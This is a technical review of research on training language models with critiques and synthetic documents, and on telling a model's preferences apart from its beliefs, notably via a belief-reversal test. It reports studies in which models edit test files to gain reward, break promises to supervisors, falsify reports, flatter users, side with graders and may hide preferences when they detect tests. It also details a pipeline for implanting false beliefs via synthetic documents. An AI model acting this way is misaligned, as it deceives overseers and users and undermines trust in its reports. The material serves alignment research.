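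Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, used very short feedback of this kind to make GPT-2 less toxic. They sorted its continuations into five grades, labelled from "very toxic" to "nontoxic", and trained it to produce each continuation after its label. They then requested "nontoxic" text, graded it and trained again, for 16 rounds. To measure the effect, they scored toxicity from 0 to 1 and recorded the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt. The average of these scores fell from 0.527 before this training to 0.082 after it. An earlier method called Quark, which marks the grades with arbitrary symbols, reached 0.148. Both methods used five grades, so the advantage of the labels probably came from what the model had already learned about the words.

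This method's successes have come from labels of a few words, and its one trial with real critiques failed. In that trial, Abadal Lloret and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write free-form comments on summaries, and judges found the resulting model no better than the starting model (it won 51% of comparisons). The researchers suspect that the critic was unreliable, since it sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary. In a dialogue experiment, labels such as "Harmless and very helpful" halved the number of harmful answers, but the same model supplied the labels and counted the harmful answers.

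Luo and colleagues had more success with critiques. They had GPT-5-nano critique answers that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave to maths problems, then trained Qwen to produce each answer when given its critique. Qwen's average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose only from 27.0% to 28.8%. In a second stage, they put praise in the prompt, collected critiques of the new answers, and trained Qwen on those answers and critiques. Accuracy reached 38.7%, about the same as the 38.4% from reinforcement learning on numerical scores from GPT-5-nano.

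The ideal result of the first stage follows from Bayes' rule:

π(y | x, c) ∝ π₀(y | x) · p(c | x, y)

π₀ is the original model, and p(c | x, y) is the probability that the critic makes comment c about answer y. Suppose the original model corrects wrong figures in 30% of its answers and goes along with them in the other 70%. The critic writes "You caught the wrong figure" after 80% of the corrections and, by mistake, after 5% of the flattering answers. When this praise is in the prompt, the probability of a correction is

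(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.87

Suppose the critic writes "You agreed with the user although the figure was wrong" after 80% of the flattering answers and 5% of the corrections. After the first stage of training, the model corrects the user only about 3% of the time when that comment is in the prompt. Averaged over all the critic's comments, weighted by how often each occurs, it still corrects the user 30% of the time. The first stage teaches the model which answers go with which comments, without changing how often it gives each kind of answer overall. The second stage can change those overall rates, because it trains on answers the model gave when the prompt contained praise.

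Luo and colleagues observed a similar split on a benchmark of 500 maths problems. The trained model scored 68.5% with a favourable comment in the prompt and 17.1% with a scathing one, compared with 63.8% for the original model. An ordinary instruction-following version of the same model scored between 76% and 78% whatever the comment. So the trained model had learned a belief about critics, namely what kind of answer each comment describes, and the prompt determined which kind it gave.

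A tester can't assign such a model a single switching point (the probability of upset above which it flatters), because that point probably depends on the comment in the prompt. The tester should measure it with praise, with criticism and with no comment. Feedback can also have effects the critic didn't intend. When Luo and colleagues included praise for concise answers, the model's answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable.

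### Distilling answers written after feedback

Developers usually want a good answer at the first attempt, without feedback in the prompt. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that showing a model critiques during reinforcement learning is not enough to achieve this. They had the model answer, receive a critique and answer again, and rewarded both attempts. The model learned to use a critique when it had one, but its first attempts at Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle, were right 35.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% after reinforcement learning without critiques.

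Their first remedy is *self-distillation*, which trains the model to give its revised answer straight away. The model answers x, receives a critique and writes y′. Training then adjusts the weights in the direction

A(y′) · ∇ log π(y′ | x), where A(y′) = R(x, y′) − (average R of the first attempts)

R is the score of an answer, and ∇ log π(y′ | x) is the change in the weights that makes y′ more probable when the prompt doesn't contain the critique. If A is negative, training makes y′ less probable.

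Subtracting the average of the first attempts lets the model learn from the revisions even when all of them succeed. Suppose one of four first attempts succeeds and all four revisions do. Each revision then has A = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The usual practice of subtracting the average of the revisions themselves would give 1 − 1 = 0, so the model would learn nothing from them, even though the critiques had worked.

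Song and colleagues also considered correcting for the model having seen the critique when it wrote y′. The correction multiplies each update by π(y′ | x) divided by the probability of y′ given the critique. This removes a bias but makes training unstable, because the ratios for the individual tokens multiply. If each token is 0.9 times as probable without the critique, an answer of 100 tokens gets a weight of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. They got better results without the correction.

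Revising and imitating is close to a special case of this method, with A set to 1 for a successful revision and 0 for a failed one. Song and colleagues tested that version, and it did worse than their full method, which also learns from failed revisions by making them less probable.

Self-distillation uses both a score and a critique, and the two can conflict. Suppose the score in the sales example comes from user ratings, and users rate flattering answers 0.7 on average and corrections 0.5. A correction then has A = 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so training makes it less probable even though the critic asked for it. The critiques affect which answers the model tries, but the score determines whether those answers become more or less probable. To attribute a change to the critiques, a tester therefore needs a second copy of the model trained on the same scores without critiques.

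Song and colleagues ran a control in which they replaced each critique with a sentence telling the model only whether its answer was correct. Self-distillation worked less well with these sentences than with the critiques, both on the logic puzzle and on maths problems.

The training target can also be the model's probabilities at every token instead of a finished answer. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, train a model that sees only the question to match the probabilities of a copy that also sees feedback. Step-by-step critiques of the model's reasoning improved results by 16.11 points over reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong verdicts, and by 5.27 points over showing the copy a reference solution. The critiques changed the targets mainly at the tokens where the reasoning went wrong. In the sales example, most of the training signal would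 presumably fall where the model accepts the 40% figure.

However, distillation transfers whatever the feedback does to the model's answers, including effects the critic may not have wanted. In an experiment in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), simulated users responded to a model's answers to harmful requests. The users were benign and praised the model's initial refusals, but over repeated rounds of distillation the model did worse on two benchmarks that test whether models refuse such requests. Perhaps models answer more obligingly after friendly feedback, and distillation made this tendency permanent.

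This experiment comes closer to measuring values than the work on puzzles and summaries, but a refusal rate also depends on what the model believes about the person asking. None of the critique experiments described here measured preferences while holding the model's beliefs fixed.

### Predicting the critique

The second method in Song and colleagues' paper trains the model to write the critique itself. It adds a loss for each attempt,

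ℓ = −log π(c | x, y)

and training maximises J − λℓ, where J is the expected total score of the model's attempts and λ sets how much critique prediction counts. Of all the methods that start from a critique of a particular answer, only this one makes the critique's own words more probable.

The table gives the results of both methods for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with a much larger model as critic. All scores are for first attempts with no feedback in the prompt.

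| Task | Reinforcement learning without critiques | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves puzzles | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH500 problems | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 competition problems | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| LitBench story writing (out of 10) | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains are large for puzzles and stories but small for competition maths, and all of them are gains in task performance.

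Song and colleagues argue that predicting critiques can improve a model's answers because scores are uninformative when the model rarely succeeds. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a learner that relies on scores needs about a thousand attempts to get a useful signal, whereas a critique comes with every attempt. Using a simplified mathematical model, they show that predicting critiques can improve the learner's internal representation of a task in ways that rare successes would not.

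In the sales example, the model would learn to write "You agreed with the user although the figure was wrong" after a flattering answer. But the loss treats the answer as given, so it does not directly make flattery less probable. A model could predict the critique perfectly and still flatter the user. The loss most directly teaches a belief about the critic, and it can affect the answers only because the model uses the same weights to write both answers and critiques.

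Training a model only to predict critiques can make it worse. Luo and colleagues trained a copy of their maths model only to predict GPT-5-nano's comments, and its average accuracy fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. They note that this kind of training can work well with detailed critiques, but theirs were brief. Song and colleagues also rewarded good answers, which may have protected their model, though the two studies also used different models and critics.

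A researcher could test whether knowing what a critic will say changes what a model prefers by training the model only to predict critiques and measuring its switching point before and after. If the model predicted the critiques accurately but its switching point stayed the same, it would have learned what the critic objects to without coming to share the objection. A later section describes reinforcement learning agents that learned to predict explanations in a similar way.

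### Explanations inside answers

A developer can ensure that a reason affects the weights by writing it into the answer used for training. A revised reply might read, "The accounts show 14%, not 40%. You would be hiring on the strength of this number, so I'd rather correct it than agree." This reply explicitly ranks correcting the user above agreeing, and training on it makes the model more likely to state that ranking as its own.

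The position of the reason affects what training does. Let e be the explanation. If it comes before the rest of the answer, training maximises

log π(e | x) + log π(y′ | x, e)

The model learns to write the reason and then to answer with the reason in view. If the explanation comes afterwards, training maximises

log π(y′ | x) + log π(e | x, y′)

The first term is then the same as in revising and imitating, and the second resembles critique prediction. As in critique prediction, the reason can affect the answer only through the shared weights.

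A tester who trains a model on explanations placed before the answer should also test how it answers without giving an explanation. If the model goes back to agreeing with wrong figures, the explanation was working as a reminder, and the training may not have changed the model's preferences. Explanations placed after the answer avoid this problem, but the model may learn them as stock wording to add to its answers.

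Research on explanations is separate from research on critiques. Scheurer and colleagues describe the results of earlier attempts to train text classifiers on explanations as mixed. A later section covers experiments that keep the actions the same and add reasons for them, including training on a constitution.

### Synthetic documents

*Synthetic document fine-tuning* trains a model on machine-written articles, memos and stories that present a claim as true. The documents need not contain any example of an assistant answering a user. The loss is −log π(d) for each document d, the same next-word objective as in pretraining. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describe versions of the same procedure:

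1. The researchers write a *universe context*, a description of a world in which the claim is true.
2. They extract a list of key facts from it.
3. For each fact, a language model lists types of document that might mention it, such as news reports or training manuals.
4. For each type, the model lists ideas for particular documents.
5. For each idea, a model writes one or more documents.
6. The researchers fine-tune the target model on the documents.

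*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* used 11 facts, with 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type, for a total of 33,000 ideas. At one to ten documents per idea, that gives 33,000 to 330,000 documents. The target model trained on them once. For *Shallow Beliefs*, researchers filtered the types and ideas for variety and generated about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, for one set of claims. They mixed these with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text.

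*Believe It or Not* (2025) tested which qualities of training documents strengthen a model's belief in a claim. It started with poor documents that were vague, contradicted the universe context and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent and stating the claim directly strengthened the model's belief substantially, while making them more realistic helped much less.

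*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a variant that resembles conditioning on feedback. The researchers put a claim in the prompt and trained the model to produce 200 to 500 documents that assume it is true. The model then treated such claims as true more readily than if it had only seen them in a prompt, but it gave them up under sustained questioning more easily than models trained in the standard way on 10,000 documents per claim.

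These experiments measured belief. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) comes closer to measuring a value, since it scores models on compassion towards animals after midtraining (a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning on demonstrations). However, it compares the effects of different kinds of later fine-tuning, so it doesn't show what critiques or reasons contribute.

To use this method on the sales critique, a researcher must first turn a comment about one answer into general claims. One set of documents could report that people who quote a wrong figure are usually glad to be corrected, and another that graders mark down answers that agree with wrong figures. Neither set would include a claim about what is worth caring about. A third set could describe an assistant that values accurate figures more than agreement, or argue that everyone should.

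The model has to infer which of these claims lies behind the critic's sentence. A researcher can instead use documents to teach each claim to a separate copy of the model, then see which copies still correct figures when they believe that both the user and the grader would prefer agreement.

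## Measuring a preference and checking that it does not rest on a belief

To find out whether critiques or documents have changed what a model prefers, a tester must measure its preferences. The easiest way is to ask the model about its values. The tester can also make the model choose between options, attach a penalty to one of them, or look for a sign of the preference inside the model. Each test is harder than the last to pass just by producing the right words, but in all of them the tester can mistake something else for a preference. Researchers have mostly tried these tests on models trained on demonstrations and comparisons, so the results are only indirect evidence about critiques.

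### Stated values

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked how models' opinions changed during training. At many points, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each question. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. They used the average of these probabilities as the model's stance.

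Training on demonstrations moved stances quickly. When the small model Llama-3-3B was trained on WildChat, a set of real users' conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of support by 0.15. Developers generally use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not views on immigration.

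Training on comparisons moved stances less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes from standard comparison datasets as minimal, though with one training method the probability of support on climate change rose by 0.27. They suspected that the changes were small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets often differ in style or tone rather than stance. To test this, they built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it.

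The outcome then depended on the training method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised the probability of support on immigration by 0.53. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) moved that probability by at most 0.02. PPO is a reinforcement learning method that uses a separate scoring model and penalises the trained model for departing from its starting point. Weakening the penalty allowed larger changes.

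If a model's stance stays the same after training on revised answers, the revisions may have taken the same stance as the originals, or the training method may have prevented the stance from changing. The tester should rule out both before concluding that critiques don't affect values.

A change of stance is also hard to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues point out that their measure does not distinguish between economic and cultural opposition to an immigration policy. An economic objection may depend on a belief about wages that new evidence would reverse. Neutral answers are even more ambiguous. The chatbot in WildChat was GPT-3.5, which often refused or stayed neutral, so a model trained on its conversations may have learned a habit of not taking sides.

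A general habit of refusing can look like a whole set of values. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, studied Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and found that its safety-related values rose during training on demonstrations and fell during direct preference optimization (DPO). They then tried to predict the changes during DPO from the training data alone. For each pair of answers, they measured how far the difference in the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes as it processes text) pointed in the direction associated with each value. The predicted changes correlated well with the actual ones (Spearman's rank correlation was 0.741, where 1 means identical rankings).

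However, most of the change came from the model refusing less often, and Sun and colleagues think their method was probably just detecting this drop in refusals. Refusing to reproduce a novel can count as respect for copyright, and refusing to write an explicit story can count as concern for children, so a model that becomes less inclined to refuse anything will seem to have less of both. A tester can reduce this problem by comparing only its answers to questions that it answered both before and after training.

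In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tried to instil 15 values, including honesty, creativity and empathy, in eight open models, one at a time. They searched existing comparison data for pairs in which exactly one answer expressed the value, and trained the models with DPO to favour that answer. The trained models then wrote texts on political topics, and another model listed the values each text expressed.

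Training raised the share of texts expressing the target value from below 2% to between 5% and 11% in three base models, which had no earlier training as assistants. In the five models already trained as assistants, it raised the share only from about 3% to about 4%. Telling those five models in the prompt to express the value, with no extra training, raised the share to between 16% and 54%. An instruction doesn't alter a model's weights and probably works by changing what the model believes its task is. If a measure responds far more to instructions than to training, a small rise after training could also come from a changed belief about the task.

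Trying to instil one value also affected others. Arora and colleagues tested for these side effects with training and instructions combined, so we can't attribute the effects to training alone. Models steered towards honesty or empathy refused harmful requests more often than before. Models steered towards creativity refused them less often than before, and even less often than models steered towards deception or violence. Steering towards any of the 15 values made the models' language more empathetic and validating. A tester who finds more honesty after critique training should therefore check whether refusals and flattery have changed too.

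The same small model selected the training pairs and scored the results, so any systematic error in how it identified empathy would affect both the selection and the scores. When people checked the selected answers, they found the target value in 99% of those chosen for violence but only 38% of those chosen for empathy. Arora and colleagues suggest that people overlook empathy because they expect it from every chatbot.

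A model's answers can also change without any training. In Geng, Chen and colleagues' *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), models answered questions about moral dilemmas and safety, debated another model for ten rounds, and then answered again. GPT-5 switched sides in 54.7% of cases. When the other model used a persuasion technique, such as offering information, the figure rose to as much as 72.7%. Geng and colleagues call these shifts changes of belief, but an answer to a moral dilemma can also reflect preferences. Trained and untrained models should therefore answer in fresh conversations or after the same text. Otherwise the tester may mistake an effect of the conversation for an effect of training.

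### Forced choices

Choosing an action commits a model to more than stating an opinion does. Geng and colleagues also gave their models tasks in which each available tool implied a position, much as booking a vegan restaurant implies some support for veganism. After the debates, GPT-5's choice of tool changed in 40.6% of cases, less often than its stated view. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 40.0% of its choices but only 24.9% of its stated views. Changes in stated views can therefore overstate or understate how much a model's actions have changed.

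Højmark and colleagues found a similar mismatch in models they had trained to have particular preferences. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to serve the grader, one to serve the users and one to serve OpenAI's leadership. They then asked each version whom it served, and gave it 54 new tasks in which it could not satisfy all three authorities.

| Trained to serve | Named this authority when asked | Acted on its wishes |
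|---|---|---|
| Grader | 99% | 67% |
| Users | 82% | 72% |
| OpenAI's leadership | 94% | 70% |

The version with the most consistent statements acted the least consistently, though with 54 tasks the differences in the last column are within the margin of error.

A forced choice can mislead if the model recognises it as a test. In one of Højmark and colleagues' tasks, the user asks for an odd number while an attached note describes a grader that rewards even ones. A late checkpoint of o3 gave an even number. In similar tests, another model sided with the users because it thought graders would reward this. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote code in the style the users wanted. The researchers picked these transcripts as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how common such reasoning is. But they show that a model can side with users because of a belief about graders.

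The switching point described earlier comes from a series of forced choices at different odds of upset. It is more informative than a single choice, but a model that treats the series as a test of honesty could stay candid whatever the odds.

### Choices with a cost

A model's preference for honesty is more convincing if being honest leaves the model worse off. In a task that Højmark and colleagues call Broken Promises Coding, a model has to finish a programming job but lacks the administrator rights it needs to use a file-editing tool. Its supervisor will grant the rights only if the model promises never to use that tool. The model can then keep its promise and fail the task, or break it and succeed. In another task, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to a regulator.

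How much a model loses by keeping its promise depends on what it believes about the grader. If it cares about its score and thinks the grader checks only whether the code works, failing the task is a loss. If the same model thinks the grader rewards honesty, it loses nothing by keeping the promise and may even score higher. To learn whether a model that keeps its promise prefers honesty, the tester must control what it believes about the grader.

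### Internal representations

Measuring something inside the model could in principle avoid these problems, because the model has less opportunity to tailor it to the question. But it is hard to know what the measured quantity represents.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, searched Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for a signal of whether it is on course to achieve its goal. They used 300 machine-written conversations in which an assistant tries to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a metaphor", by rewriting paragraphs and receiving +1 or −1 for each attempt. For the first paragraph the assistant wrote after discovering the rule, they averaged the model's activations before and after the point where the text satisfied the rule, then subtracted the "before" average from the "after" average. They call the resulting direction in activation space the value axis.

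Higher activations along this axis were associated with greater confidence. They were higher for correct code than for corrupted versions, and fell just before the model changed course on a maths problem. When the researchers increased activations along the axis, the model changed course less often and wrote code with fewer comments.

Jiang and colleagues then used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to pick a particular word from a list. That word scored highest on the axis in 21% of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. Scores also rose for ordinary sentences containing the word, and the increase was more than twenty times as large as for other words. When 20 of the copies had to use their preferred word in the names of functions and variables, they wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as if they were more confident in it.

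Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis is consistent with the model's confidence in what it is doing, rather than with how desirable the word is. Two further results are evidence against the axis measuring desirability. The rise appeared only when the word was in the model's own answer, not when it was in the user's message. Pushing a word in the user's list up the axis also didn't make the model more likely to choose it.

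That is closer to the model's belief about itself than to a preference, as this report defines them. If critiques taught a model that candid answers succeed, its activations might move up the axis whenever it was candid, even if it had no other reason to prefer candour. The signal is also weak, since the word the model had learned to pick did not score highest in almost two-thirds of trials.

### The belief-reversal test

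Højmark and colleagues devised a test of whether a model's behaviour depends on particular beliefs. They give two copies of the model opposite beliefs and measure how far the copies' behaviour differs. A large difference means the behaviour depends on those beliefs, and if the copies behave alike, it probably doesn't.

The beliefs concern what the grader rewards. A model could be honest because its developers want honesty or because the grader rewards it, and we can't tell which if the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore used synthetic documents describing a grader that rewards something different. They didn't put these claims in a prompt because the model might not believe them, or might recognise the prompt as a test.

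At first the researchers changed only one belief at a time, for example that the grader prefers code in a certain style. This didn't work, because the three versions of gpt-oss-120b changed their style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, even when it wasn't the one they served. The models' written reasoning showed why. The version that served OpenAI's leadership had learned that a fictional European law required list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python). It concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the law, so it used list comprehensions.

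The final version of the test prevents this by describing both authorities' wishes explicitly. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader G wants some feature f and another authority D wants the opposite. The second copy trains on documents with the roles reversed. The measure is then

gap = R(G wants f, D wants not-f) − R(G wants not-f, D wants f)

where R is how often a copy produces f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

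The two sides of the conflict have to be as similar as possible. For the tests of coding style, each authority had 4,600 documents totaling about 10.2 million tokens, and the researchers kept the tone and structure similar. The documents describe what the authorities want but never show an AI acting on those wishes, because the model might otherwise just imitate that behavior.

Højmark and colleagues usually report the gap in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is

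logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

and the gap is the difference between the two copies' log-odds. This scale compensates for the fact that a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. A rise from 50% to 60% is a change of 0.4 in log-odds, while a rise from 89% to 99% is a change of 2.5, although both are ten percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the test on models whose preferences they knew. On short Python tasks, it identified the right authority for all three versions of gpt-oss-120b. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to serve users leaned slightly towards the grader. They think the problem was with that version rather than the test, because the original model already favoured the grader and the training to serve users had been less effective. This is plausible, since training had still moved the model towards users, but the test identified the known preferences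 in most cases, not all.

### Results for o3 and for reward hackers

The main experiment used copies of o3 from four points in the reinforcement learning run mentioned earlier. At each point, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 more copies, covering three neutral features of coding style, six pairs of authorities and both directions of conflict. Averaged over 14 kinds of task, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the first and last points, whether the opposing authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The rise varied by task, and on programming tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the estimated probability that the gap between the grader and users had grown was only 0.171.

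The promise-breaking rates in the first section come from the same test, with honesty in place of coding style and OpenAI's leadership as the opposing authority. Each rate is based on about 300 attempts at Broken Promises Coding. The table adds the log-odds gaps.

| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points | about 0.75 |
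| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points | about 4.2 |

Højmark and colleagues give only the rates for this experiment, but the gaps follow from their formula:

- **Late:** ln(0.87/0.13) − ln(0.09/0.91) = 1.901 + 2.314 ≈ 4.2
- **Early:** ln(0.40/0.60) − ln(0.24/0.76) = −0.405 + 1.153 ≈ 0.75

Changing the documents multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 68 for the late copy and about 2 for the early copy. In the task that involved falsifying a report, the gap was also small early in training and large later.

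The late copy's honesty under the second set of documents thus rested mainly on a belief about the grader. But the difference between the early and late copies looks like a change of preference, by the definition used here. Both trained on the same documents, so they should have held the same beliefs about the grader, yet when they believed that it rewarded completion, the early copy broke its promise 40% of the time and the late copy 87%. Reinforcement learning seems to have led the model to give more weight to whatever the grader rewards.

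The result could also reflect a change in attention. The late copy mentioned the content of the documents more often in its reasoning. On ten of the kinds of task, the share of the longest-reasoning attempts that mentioned it rose from about 1% early in training to 11% later. To test this explanation, Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis for coding style using only attempts whose reasoning correctly recalled an authority's wishes. The gap in favour of the grader very probably still rose. But on each of those ten kinds of task, at most 1.1% of the early copy's attempts met this condition, so the check depends on a small and unusual sample. It makes it less likely that attention alone explains the result, but does not rule that out.

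Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The reward depended on passing tests, and the models had learned to edit the test files. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, which is consistent with Redwood's impression that the training had affected Kimi less. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned to follow the grader more generally, as well as to edit test files.

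These gaps measure how often a model used list comprehensions in short Python tasks. We can't compare the 86 points directly with o3's 78 points for broken promises, because a model may adopt a grader's preferred coding style much more readily than deceive a supervisor.

### Limits of the test

A large gap shows that a model follows its beliefs about the grader, but not why. The model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, which Højmark and colleagues call terminal reward-seeking. Or it might want approval as a means to something else, such as preventing its developers from changing it, which they call instrumental reward-seeking. Both motives produce the same gap while a grader is present. They would lead to different behavior if the grader's scores no longer had consequences for the model, because an instrumental reward-seeker would then have no reason to please the grader.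 A researcher could try to distinguish the two with additional documents reporting that developers no longer use the scores for training.

A small gap is ambiguous as well. Suppose that the two authorities' wishes have separate effects on the log-odds, which add up:

logit(p) = a + gG + dD

Here G is +1 if the grader wants f and −1 if it wants the opposite, and D is the same for the other authority. The weights g and d are how much the model responds to each of them, and a is its tendency to produce f regardless of what they want. The gap is then

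(a + g − d) − (a − g + d) = 2(g − d)

This gap is zero if the model ignores both authorities, but also if it follows both equally. To distinguish these cases, the researcher needs another pair of copies, one that believes both authorities want f and one that believes neither does. The gap between those copies is 2(g + d), and both gaps are zero only if g and d are both zero.

Besides changing beliefs, both sets of documents probably made honesty more salient to the early copy of o3. This lowers a in the formula for both copies, and the effect cancels out when we subtract, unless one set made honesty more salient than the other. Because a has changed, neither 40% nor 24% measures how often the early copy would break its promise if only its beliefs were different.

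Training on documents can weaken the preference the researcher wants to measure. The three versions of gpt-oss-120b acted on their own authority's wishes in about 70% of cases before reading the documents and in 37 to 46% afterwards. They still favoured that authority over the others, so the test could detect the preference, but not at its original strength.

It is also hard to tell whether a model that shows no gap has absorbed the beliefs. Højmark and colleagues found that models could often report the documents' claims correctly when asked, but did not always use them in a task. Asking a model directly is therefore not enough to check that it holds a belief. *Shallow Beliefs* checked this with eight kinds of test, including one that scored the model's final position after a debate.

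Finally, implanting a belief doesn't stop a model from recognising that a task is a test. Højmark and colleagues searched the models' reasoning for doubts about the implanted claims and found no clear examples, but a model can have doubts that it doesn't write down. The researchers are also unsure whether the method will work on more capable models, which might notice that someone has altered their beliefs and hide their preferences.

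Højmark and colleagues trained one copy per condition, so random variation between training runs could also affect the results. When they repeated a single condition five times with a smaller model, the rates differed by up to six percentage points, even though the document sets overlapped heavily. The late copy's 78-point gap is far larger than this, but the early copy's 16-point gap would be worth replicating.

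### Testing a model trained on critiques

In a limited search, we found no study that applies a belief-reversal test to a model trained on critiques. The test's design would need little change to work on such a model. In the sales example from the previous section, a critic objects that the model agreed with a user whose figure was wrong. After training on many such critiques, the model corrects wrong figures more often, and we want to know why.

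A researcher could take the model from before and after critique training and make two copies of each. One copy of each would read documents in which the grader rewards corrections and users prefer agreement, and the other would read documents in which the grader rewards agreement and users prefer corrections. All four copies would then answer new messages containing wrong figures, ideally about subjects the critiques never covered. The hypothetical percentages below are the share of wrong figures each copy would correct.

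| Model | Grader wants corrections, users want agreement | Grader wants agreement, users want corrections | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before critiques | 40% | 20% | 1.0 |
| After critiques, only beliefs about the grader and users changed | 40% | 20% | 1.0 |
| After critiques, stronger preference for accuracy | 80% | 60% | 1.0 |
| After critiques, more weight on the grader's wishes | 70% | 7% | 3.4 |

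If critiques changed only what the model believes about the grader and users, the documents replace those beliefs and the model behaves as it did before critique training. If the model now prefers accuracy itself, it corrects more figures than before under both sets of documents, and the gap between the two sets stays the same. The pattern in the last row resembles that of the late copy of o3, which training made more responsive to whatever the grader rewards.

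The gap alone does not distinguish the second row from the third, so the researcher has to compare the rates as well. The third row could also reflect a change in attention, if critiques taught the model to notice figures it used to overlook. The researcher can check for this with the reminder test from the first section, which here is a neutral note that the accounts are attached.

The last row is especially important because, as the previous section noted, a model can learn what a critic objects to without sharing the objection. Højmark and colleagues mention preliminary evidence from earlier work that training against deceptive behaviour generalised significantly worse when a model was more aware of its graders during training. If the critic and the grader want different things, the documents should describe the critic as a separate authority.

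A stricter version would add copies of the model that believe both the grader and users want agreement. If a copy still corrects figures, it has a tendency towards accuracy that doesn't depend on pleasing either of them. If it stops, critiques may still have taught it a preference worth having, such as a wish to give users what they want.

Because training on documents can weaken a preference whatever their subject, the researcher should also train a copy of each model on the same number of documents about an unrelated subject. If this also removes much of the critique-trained model's tendency to correct figures, then a loss after training on the documents about graders and users is weak evidence that the tendency rested on a belief.

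## Same behaviour, different explanations

Researchers use a belief-reversal test after a model's behaviour has changed, to find out why. They can also build a comparison into training by teaching two copies of a model the same actions, from the same demonstrations or rewards, and varying only the explanations. Both explanations support the same actions during training, so the researchers then test the copies on new cases where the explanations support different actions.

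When developers train on critiques in the usual way, the critiques and the target answers change together, so either could cause a later change in behaviour. Here the copies are trained on the same answers, so any reliable difference between them must come from the explanations. Researchers need more controls to tell whether the explanations changed the model's beliefs, its preferences or what it attends to.

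### Explanations that mention one feature

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) used an early version of this design in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*. Their reinforcement learning agents moved around a two-dimensional room with four objects and earned a reward for walking onto the odd one out. In training, the odd object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, like a striped red triangle among three plain blue squares, so an agent could earn every reward by using any one of the three features. In the test, one object had an unusual colour, another an unusual shape, a third an unusual texture, and the fourth nothing unusual, so the agent's choice showed which feature it was using.

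Some agents also learned to predict explanations. When an agent stood beside an object, it had to predict a description of that object. After making a choice, it had to predict an explanation of why the choice was right or wrong, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". Each agent's explanations mentioned only one of the three features. The agent produced this text through a separate output, so the explanations never directly guided its actions, and it didn't need them in the test.

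| Feature | Chosen without explanations | Chosen after explanations that mention only this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

Without explanations, the agents favoured colour, which is the easiest of the three features for such networks to learn. Explanations about texture raised the share of texture choices by an average of 71 percentage points over three training runs, although choosing by texture earned no more reward than choosing by colour.

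This looks like a change in attention. The agents began with no knowledge of language, so the words could not have persuaded them of anything. Colours and textures varied independently across episodes, so an agent could predict the word "striped" only if its network represented texture. Once it did, the agent could also use texture to choose. Lampinen and colleagues think predicting labels other than language would probably work too.

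However, the text that followed a choice also made a claim about what earns a reward, and the agents may have learned something like a belief from it. A researcher could check this by training agents only on the descriptions of objects, which don't mention right or wrong. If agents that predicted descriptions of texture still chose by texture, the claim about rewards would be unnecessary. Lampinen and colleagues compared the two kinds of text on other tasks and found that either was enough for agents to learn the basic two-dimensional task. In a harder task, where agents had to experiment to discover which feature mattered, they learned nothing at the hard levels without the text that followed their choices (a critique, by the definitions used here).

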